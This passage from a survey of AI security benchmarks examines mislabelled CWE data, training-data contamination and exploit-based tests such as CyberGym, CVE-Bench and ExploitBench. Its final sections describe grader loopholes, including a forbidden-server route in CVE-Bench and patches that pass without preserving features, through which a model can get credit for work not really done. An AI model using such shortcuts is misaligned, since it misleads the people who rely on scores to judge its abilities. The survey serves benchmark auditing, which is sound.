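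Even a few invalid items can change the ranking when the leading models have nearly the same score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before other researchers revised the test and the second-highest afterwards.

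### Real flaws that count as false alarms

In tests of vulnerability detection, missing records can make a model's precision look lower than it is. In another constructed example, a model raises 100 alerts. Forty are for recorded flaws, 20 are for real flaws that nobody has recorded, and 40 are false. An evaluator who checks the alerts against CVE records will report a precision of 40%, when the true figure is 60%.

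Unrecorded flaws can make a model's recall look too high. If the code has 50 recorded flaws and 50 unrecorded ones, and the model finds 40 of the recorded flaws and 20 of the unrecorded ones, its measured recall is 80% (40 of 50) but its true recall is 60% (60 of 100). The 20 unrecorded flaws it found are also counted as false alarms, which makes the model look more prone to false alarms than it is.

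*BugScope* (2025) reports a test of a bug-finding tool with 33 known bugs. The tool found 29 of them, along with eight new bugs and six false alarms. Its precision was 86%, but would have been 67% if only the known bugs had counted as correct. RepoAudit, a competing tool, found 14 known bugs and one new one, with 28 false alarms, so its precision would have fallen only from 35% to 33%. A tool that finds more unrecorded bugs loses more from this kind of scoring, although the better tool would still have been well ahead here.

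### Why one classifier scores 75.6%, 86.5% and 87.4%

Even correct CWE reference labels can lower a model's score, because many are broader or narrower than an equally correct answer. On CTIBench, whose reference labels come unchanged from the NVD, Mosievskiy's small classifier scored 75.6% by exact match and 86.5% when Mosievskiy also accepted a direct parent or child of the reference label.

The classifier had missed 244 of the 1,000 items, and this rule turned 109 of those misses into right answers. Many of them were the over-specific answers that had kept its exact-match score on CWE-787 items down to 24.2%. On CTIBench's second set of 1,000 older records, the rule did the same for 110 misses and raised the score to 82.8%.

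The 87.4% is an exact-match score, but it comes from Mosievskiy's own test set, which includes a record only if the NVD and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it the same CWE. Such records tend to be easier to classify.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 records are clear and 200 are ambiguous, and that two labellers agree on 95% of the clear ones and 40% of the ambiguous ones. If the test keeps only the records they agree on, it has 760 clear records and 80 ambiguous ones, so the ambiguous share falls from 20% to under 10%. A model that gets 90% of clear records and 40% of ambiguous ones right would score 80% on the full set and 85% on the filtered one without having improved.

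Mosievskiy's filtered test seems easy. A much simpler classifier, based on how often words and pairs of words appear, scored 84.9% on it. The filter also favours the main classifier, which learned from Sonnet's labels, because the test leaves out every record on which Sonnet and the NVD disagreed.

The same thing happens with CWEAgent, which matched the NVD's label on 85% of the records chosen for their clear labels but on only 49.7% of those in the full audit. A filtered test is still useful for measuring how a model does on clear cases, but its score shouldn't be compared with one from an unfiltered test.

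### Items that every model misses

If no model gets an item right, the label may be wrong. Alam and colleagues' results for individual items make it possible to check some examples from CTIBench. All five of the models they tested missed the following three:

- **A technique number.** The question asks which of four consecutive numbers stands for "System Information Discovery" in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The answer, T1426, is correct for the part of the catalogue that covers mobile devices. The models simply didn't know the number.
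- **An allowlist.** The question asks which strategy aims to create a list of valid inputs. The expected answer is "Assume all input is malicious", which is how MITRE's advice on such lists begins. Taken out of context it is a poor answer, and all five models chose "Use canonicalized data" instead.
- **An SSH key.** A remote user can get into a SonicWall management system "using existing SSH key". The reference label is CWE-1188, which covers insecure default settings. Two models answered CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials, which fits the description about as well.

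None of the three clearly has a wrong label. The first is hard, the second is badly worded, and the third lacks the information needed to choose between two reasonable answers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), an analysis of 11 general benchmarks, found that when even a strong model can't settle on an answer, the question is often underspecified or too broad. An item that every model misses is worth reviewing, but the misses alone don't justify changing its label. Agreement among models on a different answer is also weak evidence that the label is wrong, since Alam and colleagues found that the larger models often make the same mistakes on the multiple-choice questions.

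A poor label can also go unnoticed when models give the same answer. One description concerns an Android component with "a possible information disclosure due to an incorrect bounds check". The reference label is the broad CWE-119, and three of the five models chose it. The more precise CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read, is probably better, but a model that gave it would have been marked wrong.

Truong and colleagues find suspect items more systematically. If a total score summarizes ability well, models that do well overall should be more likely to get any given item right, and models that get one item right should be more likely to get others right. Their method flags items where these correlations are unusually low or negative. They applied it to nine benchmarks, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items had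 a real fault.

One CTIBench item fits this pattern. It describes a database command that lets attackers import arbitrary files, and its reference label is CWE-22, Path Traversal. Only Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the five models overall, matched it. This could easily be chance, because Alam and colleagues' results cover only five models from three organisations, while Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a related method that looks for unusual items by comparing models in order of ability, mainly within the Qwen3 family. Using one family is easier to arrange, but its models are likely to share many mistakes.

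Both methods would probably miss the Android item. If strong models tend to repeat a poor label, matching it correlates with a high total score, so the item appears sound.

### Giving credit for near misses

Hierarchy-aware scoring allows for labels that differ in detail, but researchers use different rules for it. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) accepts a child of the reference label, such as CWE-78 when the reference is CWE-77. *From SFT to RL* (2026) uses direct parent-child links, as Mosievskiy does. If the reference is CWE-416 (Use After Free), it accepts the parent, CWE-825, but not broader entries such as CWE-119.

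*Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) replaces right-or-wrong scoring with a penalty called ALPHA. The penalty is the number of steps between the answer and the reference label in the CWE hierarchy, multiplied by a factor for the kind of error. The factor is 2.0 for an answer that is too broad and 1.8 for one on another branch. For an answer that is too specific, it ranges from 1.1 to 1.8 and is lowest when the reference label has many levels below it.

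The table applies these rules to five answers when the reference label is CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write.

| Answer | Relation to CWE-787 | Exact match | Child also counts | Parent or child also counts | ALPHA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-787 | Same | Right | Right | Right | 0 |
| CWE-122 | Child | Wrong | Right | Right | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| CWE-119 | Parent | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.0 |
| CWE-118 | Grandparent | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4.0 |
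| CWE-125 | Sibling | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3.6 |

The last two penalties are questionable. CWE-118 is vague but true of any out-of-bounds write. CWE-125 is false because it describes a read, yet it gets the smaller penalty. Adnan and Kuhn chose the factors by judgment, and want to penalise vague answers heavily because such answers do little to help a programmer fix the code. That makes sense for their purpose, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model understood the flaw might well prefer to penalise the false answer more.

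Accepting parents and children of the reference label can also be too lenient. If the label is CWE-119, both CWE-125 and CWE-787 count as right, so a model can get credit without correctly identifying whether the program was reading or writing. Accepting parents also rewards vague answers, since a model could answer CWE-119 for every out-of-bounds read or write and get full marks on items labelled CWE-125 or CWE-787. For labels from the NVD's short list, it seems best to accept more specific answers but not broader ones, and to report the exact-match score as well.

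Giving credit for a parent or child of the reference label doesn't help when a model picks the wrong branch of the CWE hierarchy. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested eight models on naming the CWE of flaws in systems software. On average, 86.5% of their answers were at the right level of detail but on the wrong branch, and 4.2% were exact matches. (Mosievskiy's hierarchy-aware score is also 86.5%, by coincidence.) At most about 9% of the answers could have gained from parent or child credit, whereas Mosievskiy's classifier gained on 45% of its misses. Hierarchy-aware scoring therefore helps models that are nearly right much more than models that usually pick the wrong branch.

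### Accepting several answers

A more precise remedy is for experts to decide which answers are acceptable for each item. The SonicWall item could accept both CWE-1188 and CWE-798, which are on different branches. Nong and colleagues judged answers in roughly this way on their 100 clearly labelled records:

| System | Exact match | Any defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 83% |
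| TreeVul, a classifier trained on code changes | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 59% |

The systems stayed in the same order, but the weaker ones gained more. The effect would probably be larger on ordinary records, since the ones used here had unusually clear labels.

This approach takes much more work than an automatic rule, and reviewers who see a model's answer first may persuade themselves to accept it. Ideally, they should list the acceptable answers before any model is tested. If a new model later gives a reasonable answer that isn't on the list, they can add it and rescore all the models.

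### Reviewing the disagreements

Reviewing only the items where a model disagrees with the label saves time, but it can favour that model. In the constructed example, model B repeats 90 of the 150 wrong labels, so a review of B's disagreements can find only the other 60. If B was right on all 60 and reviewers correct those labels, B's score rises to 89.8% and A's to about 86.5%, so the worse model is still ahead. A review of A's disagreements would find all 150 wrong labels and put A at 95% and B at 80.8%.

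It is safer to review every item on which at least one of several different models disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of the rest. Northcutt and colleagues' work supports taking the random sample. They first estimated that about 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, using a program to flag suspicious photographs and people to check them. Experts then looked at 1,000 photographs the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of their labels, which suggests that the true figure for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

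Models can do some of the checking. Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to review 100 GSM8K questions, and it identified invalid ones with 98% precision. But most of the faults were in the automatic grading, such as accepting "$7" but not "$7.00", which are much easier to spot than a wrong CWE. CWEAgent's results are a better guide to how well models check vulnerability labels, and people confirmed only 77% of the labels it flagged.

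### Reporting a ceiling

Test builders can also estimate the exact-match score a perfect model would get. Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen items and find 30 wrong labels, or 15%. Given the sample size, the true share of wrong labels is probably between 11% and 21%, so a perfect model would score between 79% and 89%. Reporting that range would be more informative than making the usual assumption that 100% is possible.

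Differences in detail can lower the ceiling much further. In Nong and colleagues' audit, the NVD either agreed with CWEAgent or disagreed and was right on 65% of the records. A model that matched the NVD on these records and gave CWEAgent's answer on the rest would make no clear mistakes by the audit's standards, but would score only 65% on exact match. GPT-5 already scores higher on CTIBench, at 72.8%. The two sets of records differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models gain many points by labelling in the NVD's style.

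The ceiling is therefore the highest score that a model that is always right can get, but a model that makes the same labeling errors as the database can score higher. A score well above the estimated ceiling would be a reason to check whether the model is repeating wrong labels.

Scores also need their own interval, such as the 95% interval of 72.8% to 78.2% that Mosievskiy gives for the 75.6% score. This interval reflects only the chance selection of the 1,000 test records, so it would be just as narrow if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

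It would also help if researchers published every model's answer to every item. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that models with similar totals can succeed on different items. Items on which models performed similarly often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", so a preference for one answer may affect a model's results. On a CWE test, readers could use the published answers to check whether a model's points come mostly from a few labels it chooses often, and anyone who later found a wrong reference label could rescore all the models without rerunning them.

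## 2024 to 2026: models that may have seen the answers in training

A model can also match a reference label because the record was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Nearly everything a test builder uses is on the open web, including the description, the CWE number, the severity score and, for open-source software, the patch. Suppliers, Linux distributions and news sites copy or paraphrase the same material. Many benchmarks are also public, along with their answers. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that Juliet and many reproduced CVE examples are probably in the training data of models that work with code.

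### Remembering a record, a patch or a habit

A model that remembers a CVE record can give its CWE number without analysing the flaw. Memory helps most on tests like CTIBench, where the prompt contains the CVE description word for word, and it helps even when the label is wrong. A model that remembered the record for the Vim flaw CVE-2022-1160 would answer CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) and get the point, although the flaw is an out-of-bounds read.

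Remembering a patch helps a model on tests that use code. If its training data included the current version of a project, the model may recognize that an older function lacks a check, or the repaired version may be more familiar to it. Either could let it tell the two versions apart without understanding the flaw.

A model can also learn the NVD's labelling habits, such as filing heap overflows under CWE-787. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the test items needn't be in the training data, but it raises exact-match scores even on records that the model has never seen. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, trained small open models on 16 security tasks, rewarding them for reproducing the recorded answer. The training used CVE records from before 2025, and the test used records from 2025. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at CWE mapping rose from 48.4% to 68.8%, close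 to what GPT-5 scores on the same test. Some of that gain is probably a better grasp of weaknesses and some is probably habit, and the test can't separate them. (The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep partly by its score on a sample that included 200 of the 2,000 test questions, but that could hardly account for 20 points.)

### Looking for traces of memory

Direct searches for memorised records have found little. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tried to get commercial models to reproduce commit messages and complete functions from PrimeVul, but no model succeeded even once. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), three models saw only the file names from a public set of Java test programs and had to guess which programs were vulnerable. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

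These probes are demanding, since a model might recognise a function it can't recite. OmniVul is more informative, since its best model named the right CVE from the code alone 14% of the time. Models therefore recognise some records, but not most. Developers can also hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that detection methods can miss it, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model never saw the test.

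### A comparison with one closed-source system

Another approach is to test models on code they can't have seen. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues did this in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, a paper for the 2025 ASE conference on automated software engineering. They compared 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects, all with CVE records, with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with 1.7 million lines of private code. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Teamscale.

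The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o. Each model received the pre-fix versions of all the files that the developers had changed to fix a flaw, and had to name the methods (functions) that needed fixing. Naming at least one method that the developers had changed counted as finding the flaw. Any other vulnerability it reported counted as a false alarm.

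The table gives averages over the five models. The middle rows split the open-source flaws by the year of the CVE record.

| Vulnerabilities | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, all | 100 | 56% | 67% | 59% |
| Open source, before 2023 | 81 | 58% | 70% | 61% |
| Open source, 2023 or later | 19 | 45% | 56% | 48% |
| Closed source | 35 | 34% | 45% | 37% |

All five models did worse on the closed-source flaws, and the fall in precision was statistically significant for four of them (all except Gemini).

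This is good evidence that scores on public Java projects overstate how well these models would have done on Teamscale, but much weaker evidence that contamination is the reason. Teamscale has one development team with a consistent style, and its flaws may be unusually hard to find because the static analysers the team already uses may have caught the easy ones.

The two sets also contain different flaws. Dozono and colleagues sorted them into "access control" and "injection" because Teamscale had too few examples of the specific CWEs found in the open-source set. All 46 open-source flaws under "access control" are path traversal (CWE-22), which often leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. The 25 closed-source ones are more varied, and some, such as missing permission checks, are harder to spot without knowing who should have access. F1 fell by an average of 27 points for access control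 and 16 points for injection. GPT-4o did slightly better on the closed-source injection flaws than on the open-source ones, though only ten were closed-source.

A single closed system can show that public scores don't always carry over, but not how much of the gap is due to memorization. Measuring that would take several closed systems with flaws matched to the public ones. Such data is hard to share because publishing it could put it in training data, so the researchers offer theirs only to individual research groups.

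### Splitting records by date

The split by year was meant as a second test of contamination. All five models had a lower F1 on the later flaws, but the differences were statistically significant only for o3-mini (recall and F1) and GPT-4o (recall). Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only 19 later flaws.

The dividing line is also too early. The models' training data ended between October 2023 and October 2024, but the "later" group starts in January 2023, and only one of its records is from 2024. The training data for the two Claude models could include all or nearly all of that group, and the data for the other three could include much of it.

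*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) checks for memorization using each model's own training cutoff. Its date-based test set has 12,139 Java methods linked to CVE records from July 2023 onwards. 12% of the methods have records from before GPT-4o's cutoff, and 59% have records from before Claude Sonnet 4's. If memorization were helping, models should do worse once those methods are removed. On a sample of 200 methods, six of eight models did better, one did the same and one did slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 rose from 44% to 48%. The sample is too small to draw conclusions from differences of a few points, but there is no sign of a large benefit from memorization.

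Other date splits give similar results. *Calibration Without Comprehension* compares model performance on 628 Linux code samples whose CVE records date from 2024 or earlier and 206 whose records date from 2025, and finds no measurable advantage on the older ones. One reason is that a CVE can appear in a training set without the answer. In 84% of the samples that looked contaminated, the training data contained nothing useful to memorise, for example because the vulnerable function was missing. The best model was right only 52.1% of the time, so these models hadn't memorised the older answers. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models made reasoning errors about as often on CVEs newer than their training data as on older ones.

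So far, remembering individual records seems to add little to models' scores for finding flaws in code. Larger models may remember more, and tests that supply the CVE description make recall easier.

### Keeping the answers out

The simplest countermeasure is to test a model only on CVEs published after its training data ends. However, details of a flaw and its fix are usually public before the CVE record is, so the model may still have seen the patch. It is safer to use the earliest date on which the details, the fix or the record became public. The vulnerable code may be years older still, but a model that saw it without a label would have learned little about the answer.

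Removing the test CVEs from the training data works for older records too, but only the people who train a model can do it. Mosievskiy did this for CTIBench. Matching by CVE number alone can miss copies of the test text, because the same description can appear under several numbers, as it does in 291 groups of Microsoft records.

A third option is to keep rebuilding the test. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) replaced CTIBench's fixed questions with a program that fetches records from the NVD's download service. For CWE mapping, the program takes every record published between two chosen dates and keeps only the latest of any that have the same description. It also applies the one-label and 25-word rules that *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* later adopted.

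The published version has 2,000 CWE questions from January to July 2025. GPT-5 got 71.6% right, GPT-4o 71.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.2%. The questions are now well over a year old, so someone would have to run the program again to keep the test current. The researchers released a tenth of the CWE questions and planned to share the rest on request, but this does little to keep the answers out of training data because they are all in the NVD.

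Comparing AthenaBench with CTIBench gives a rough check for contamination. CTIBench's records are from 2024, probably too late for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to have seen them in training. Both models still scored about nine points lower on AthenaBench, so something other than memorization made the newer test harder. One possible reason is that CNAs assign a growing share of the labels, and their labels can be more specific than NIST's. GPT-5 came out more than a year after CTIBench and could have seen its answers in training. If it had relied on them, its score should have dropped more than the older models' scores did, but it dropped only about one point, from 72.8%.

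This is weak evidence, because different teams ran the two tests with slightly different prompts, and such details can change scores a lot. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a security benchmark that cut off models' output at the first line break. One model began its reasoning with a line break and so gave no answers at all. Fixing this and related settings raised that model's score by 85.9 points. Researchers who measure contamination by comparing an old test with a new one should run both in exactly the same way.

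### TOSSS: choosing the safer version

Damie, Ertan and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, also wanted a test they could extend with new CVEs. They show a model two versions of a function, from before and after a security fix, in random order. In the basic prompt, they ask which version the model prefers, without mentioning security. In a second prompt, they ask for the more secure one. The score is the share of pairs for which the model picks the repaired version, so guessing gives 0.5.

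They tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. Scores ranged from 0.48, for Mistral Large 2512 on C and C++ with the basic prompt, to 0.89, for Kimi K2.5 on the same code with the security prompt. Mentioning security in the prompt raised the average by only two or three points, and it lowered the score of Codestral, a model specialised for coding, from 0.68 to 0.61 on C and C++.

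These scores look far better than those of similar models on PrimeVul's pairs, but the task is easier because the model sees both versions together and must choose one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.86 with the basic prompt. That fits Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that Opus 4.8 was right about nine times in ten when it gave the two versions different verdicts.

TOSSS can take in new CVEs, but the reported test drew all its pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from MegaVul, a dataset that has been public since 2024. The repaired functions are probably also in many later copies of the same projects, so a model asked only which version it prefers might choose the more familiar one. It might also choose the repaired version because it has learned that fixes usually add a check. Damie and colleagues themselves warn about training on vulnerability data that later serves as a test.

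Running TOSSS on fixes made after a model's training data ended would help settle this. In those fixes, the vulnerable version is the familiar one, so a model that relies on familiarity should do much worse, perhaps worse than guessing.

### Fresh labels and settled labels

The newest records are the safest from contamination, but their labels have had the least time to be corrected. A CNA may not have named the weakness yet, CISA may have supplied a label that it will later withdraw, and NIST no longer labels most new records. The NVD later replaces some wrong labels, as Nong and colleagues' test cases show, but a benchmark built before then would have used the wrong ones.

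A higher rate of wrong labels in newer records can look like contamination. Suppose a model is right on 80% of both old and new records, 4% of the old labels and 10% of the new ones are wrong, and the model's mistakes never match a wrong label. It would score 76.8% on the old records and 72% on the new ones without having memorised anything.

An older model can serve as a control if its training data ended before either set of records appeared. If its score drops five points from the old set to the new one, the drop comes from the labels or the difficulty of the records. Only a larger drop in a newer model's score would suggest that it had memorized answers from the old set.

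Test builders can also get some of the benefit of both fresh records and settled labels. They can test a model on records published after its training data ended, save its answers, and score them again a year later against the corrected labels. Waiting allows time for corrections without exposing the model to the answers, because its responses are already saved. The final score would come too late for anyone choosing a model today, and many labels will never be corrected unless someone pays experts to check them. But saving the answers and a dated copy of the labels takes little effort.

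### Looking up the answer

None of these date limits help if the model can search the web during the test, because it can search for the CVE description it was given and read the CWE number in the NVD. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem under the name "search-time data contamination".

Alam and colleagues therefore did not test web search on AthenaBench's CWE and severity questions. They allowed it on three other tasks, whose questions paraphrase their sources to make the answers harder to find. With web search, GPT-5's accuracy at naming the group behind an attack rose from 39% to 63%, and its F1 at recommending defences rose from 32.6% to 51.9%. In one example, GPT-5 gave the right defence despite the paraphrasing and linked to the page in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue that recommends it.

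Analysts look things up as part of their job, so a test of how well a model handles known vulnerabilities should arguably allow searches. But a newly found flaw has no record to look up. A test meant to predict how well a model handles new flaws should block the vulnerability databases and their many copies, or restrict searches to pages from before each flaw in the test became public. Researchers should also save the list of pages the model opened, so that readers can check whether any of them contained the answer.

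## 2024 to 2026: checking answers by running the software

Looking up a CVE record gives a model the CWE number, but usually not an input that makes the program fail. Some newer tests ask for exactly that. In a typical design, the model gets the source code of a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. The evaluator runs the input on the version from just before the fix and on the version from just after. The model passes if the old version fails and the new one doesn't. In another common design, the model writes a patch. The evaluator then checks that the program still builds, that an input known to trigger the flaw no longer does, and ideally that the program still passes its ordinary tests. (CWEval does something similar for code that models write from scratch.)

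Both designs check the model's answer against the behaviour of two versions of a program instead of a CWE number. A wrong CWE label therefore can't lower the model's score, but the new reference can be wrong in other ways.

### What a sanitizer adds

The evaluator needs a reliable sign that the program has failed, but many memory errors give none. OpenSSL, for example, could keep running normally while Heartbleed leaked its memory. A sanitizer makes such errors visible. It is a compiler option that adds checks around operations such as reading and writing memory. If an operation goes out of bounds, the check stops the program and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it.

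Google's OSS-Fuzz service also relies on sanitizers. Since 2016 it has fuzzed more than 1,000 open-source projects, which means running them on huge numbers of random inputs. It stores the inputs that cause crashes and regularly checks whether they still do. CVE records usually lack such inputs, so OSS-Fuzz is a much easier starting point for a test that runs software.

### Getting old bugs to run again

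An old program often won't build any more, because the other software it depends on has changed or moved. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, cite an earlier project that spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities. Their own system automates the work for bugs from OSS-Fuzz:

1. It rebuilds the vulnerable version, together with the versions of other software that the program used at the time, and checks that the stored input crashes it.
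2. It rebuilds the version that OSS-Fuzz lists as fixed and checks that the same input no longer does.
3. It searches the commits in between, halving the range each time, for the first one that stops the crash.

ARVO reproduced 81 of a random sample of 100 bugs, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37. The full collection has 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects, but Mei and colleagues link only 221 of them to CVE numbers. Even if they missed some links, an evaluator who checked a model's alerts only against CVE records would probably count most correct alerts about such flaws as false alarms.

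*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from 38,201 CVE records of flaws in open-source software. Of these, 4,836 had good enough bug reports, and 898 of those also had a sanitizer report. Language-model agents then tried to build each program, find or write an input that triggers the flaw, and isolate the fix. They succeeded for 200, or about one in 190 of the original records. Three projects (gpac, ImageMagick and mruby) account for 95 of the 200. The agents succeeded with 62% of the candidates from mruby but only 4% of those from PHP, a much larger and more complex program.

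### How each benchmark judges success

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from OSS-Fuzz bugs, 1,368 of them obtained through ARVO, a collection of bugs. The model gets the vulnerable code and a short description of the bug, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the fix's commit message. It must produce an input that triggers a sanitizer in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 on 22.0% of a 300-task sample.

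GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) points out that the descriptions in CyberGym and the sanitizer reports in SEC-bench can name the vulnerable function, so both benchmarks mainly test whether a model can reproduce a known flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, tests discovery, reproduction and repair together on 920 vulnerabilities.

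SEC-bench has two tasks for each of its 200 CVEs. In the first, the model must write an input that makes the sanitizer report the right type of error in the expected place. In the second, it gets a working input and must patch the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best results were 18.0% on the first task and 34.0% on the second. Small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better, because when Lee and colleagues ran one model five times, its success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

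*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on web applications, where sanitizers are of little use. It uses 40 CVEs from the NVD, all with "critical" severity scores, and includes a working copy of each application. The model succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as making the site unresponsive, changing its database or logging in as the administrator. The best system succeeded on 13% of the tasks when given the NVD's description of the flaw and 10% without it.

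A crash is only the first step towards an attack, so *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets. Its 41 tasks are bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the patch as well as the vulnerable code. It can earn up to 16 points, called flags, in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. Programs check every flag, so no language model has to judge the result. Eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, but none ran code of its own choice in the main set-up. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, did so on 18 of the 41 bugs.

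### Scores by late 2026

| | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Best first result | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz bugs | 1,507 | 22.0% (GPT-5, 300 tasks) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| CVE-Bench | Critical web CVEs in the NVD | 40 | 13% | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, 34 tasks) |
| SEC-bench | CVEs in C and C++ projects | 200 | 18.0% triggering, 34.0% patching | 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro (GPT-6 Astra) |
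| ExploitBench | V8 bugs | 41 | Ran code of its choice on 18 bugs (Mythos Preview) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The later CyberGym figure comes from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The CVE-Bench figure comes from *CyberEvolver* (2026), which takes it from OpenAI's system card for the model, a report on the model's abilities and risks. SEC-bench Pro is a harder successor to SEC-bench, with 344 tasks from two browser engines and the Linux kernel, so the two benchmarks' scores aren't comparable.

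Scores on CyberGym rose from about 20% to over 80% in roughly a year. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have used it in system cards. By September 2026 it was too easy for the best models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 drops it "due to saturation".

Models with very different abilities can get similar scores on a nearly saturated test, as Epoch AI argued about several of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs to run code of its own choice. GPT-5.5 did this with no bugs in the main set-up and with one when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool.

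ExploitBench did not stay difficult for long either. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 ran code of its own choice in 222 of 410 attempts. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. OpenAI also used this result in judging whether the model had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber risk.

The perfect score doesn't carry over to newer bugs. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reprints OpenAI's results, the model scored 39.0% on flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, fell from 78.5% on the public set to 11.5% on the newer one. Contamination may explain some of the gap, since the public set's patches date back as far as 2024 and people may have published attacks on the same bugs. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, 39.0% is probably the better guide to how the newer model would do on a new V8 bug.

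### Fixes that fix nothing

A test that compares two versions depends on the second version being fixed. Mei and colleagues found that about 1,500 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, or 14.5%, were wrong. Some crashes couldn't be triggered consistently, and some of the listed fixes hadn't fixed anything. For one buffer overflow, the fix listed by OSS-Fuzz was a commit that only changed a README file, and the real fix came nearly two years later. In more than 300 cases, the latest version of the program still crashed.

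Some of ARVO's fixes are wrong, because a change such as a new compiler setting can stop an input from reaching a bug without repairing it. Mei and colleagues estimate from manual checks that 89.4% of ARVO's patches are correct. They sampled only bugs that also appear in a simpler dataset. The programs in that overlap depend on 0.83 other components on average, compared with 4.05 across ARVO, so the share of correct patches in the whole collection may be lower.

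An incomplete patch can cause CyberGym to mark a correct answer wrong. If a model finds a route to the flaw that the patch doesn't block, its input crashes both the unpatched and patched versions, which CyberGym counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues found 18 such patches by studying inputs that had crashed the patched versions, and replaced those versions with fully fixed ones. Better models may well find more incomplete patches.

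### Weak tests and shortcuts

SEC-bench accepts a model's patch if the program builds and the original input no longer triggers the sanitizer. It doesn't require the program to pass its ordinary tests, so a patch that deleted the whole feature could pass. Lee and colleagues checked their reference patches for this problem by hand, but they judged the models' patches only by the automatic rule. The 34.0% could therefore include some repairs that no developer would accept. Lee and colleagues also removed ready-made fixes from the bug reports, since a model could have copied them.

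*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of CVE-Bench's creators, provides a checklist for tests like these, covering two main conditions. A model should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should report success only if the model completed the task. The paper applies the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, mostly outside security. Seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. In one benchmark, a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one section, because those tasks were impossible and the right response was to change nothing.

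They also used the checklist on CVE-Bench and found two serious faults:

- **A command that never ran.** Some attacks extract information from a database by making it pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had carried it out. This inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 tasks.
- **An open door.** For one of the eight outcomes, the model had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The model could contact that server directly, and the grader gave it credit. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10 points.

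The first fault can't have inflated the original results by 32.5 points, because the best of them was only 13%, so that figure must come from other runs. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench includes fixes based on the checklist, but according to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex is on version 1.0. That score may therefore be too high, and it isn't directly comparable with scores on later versions.

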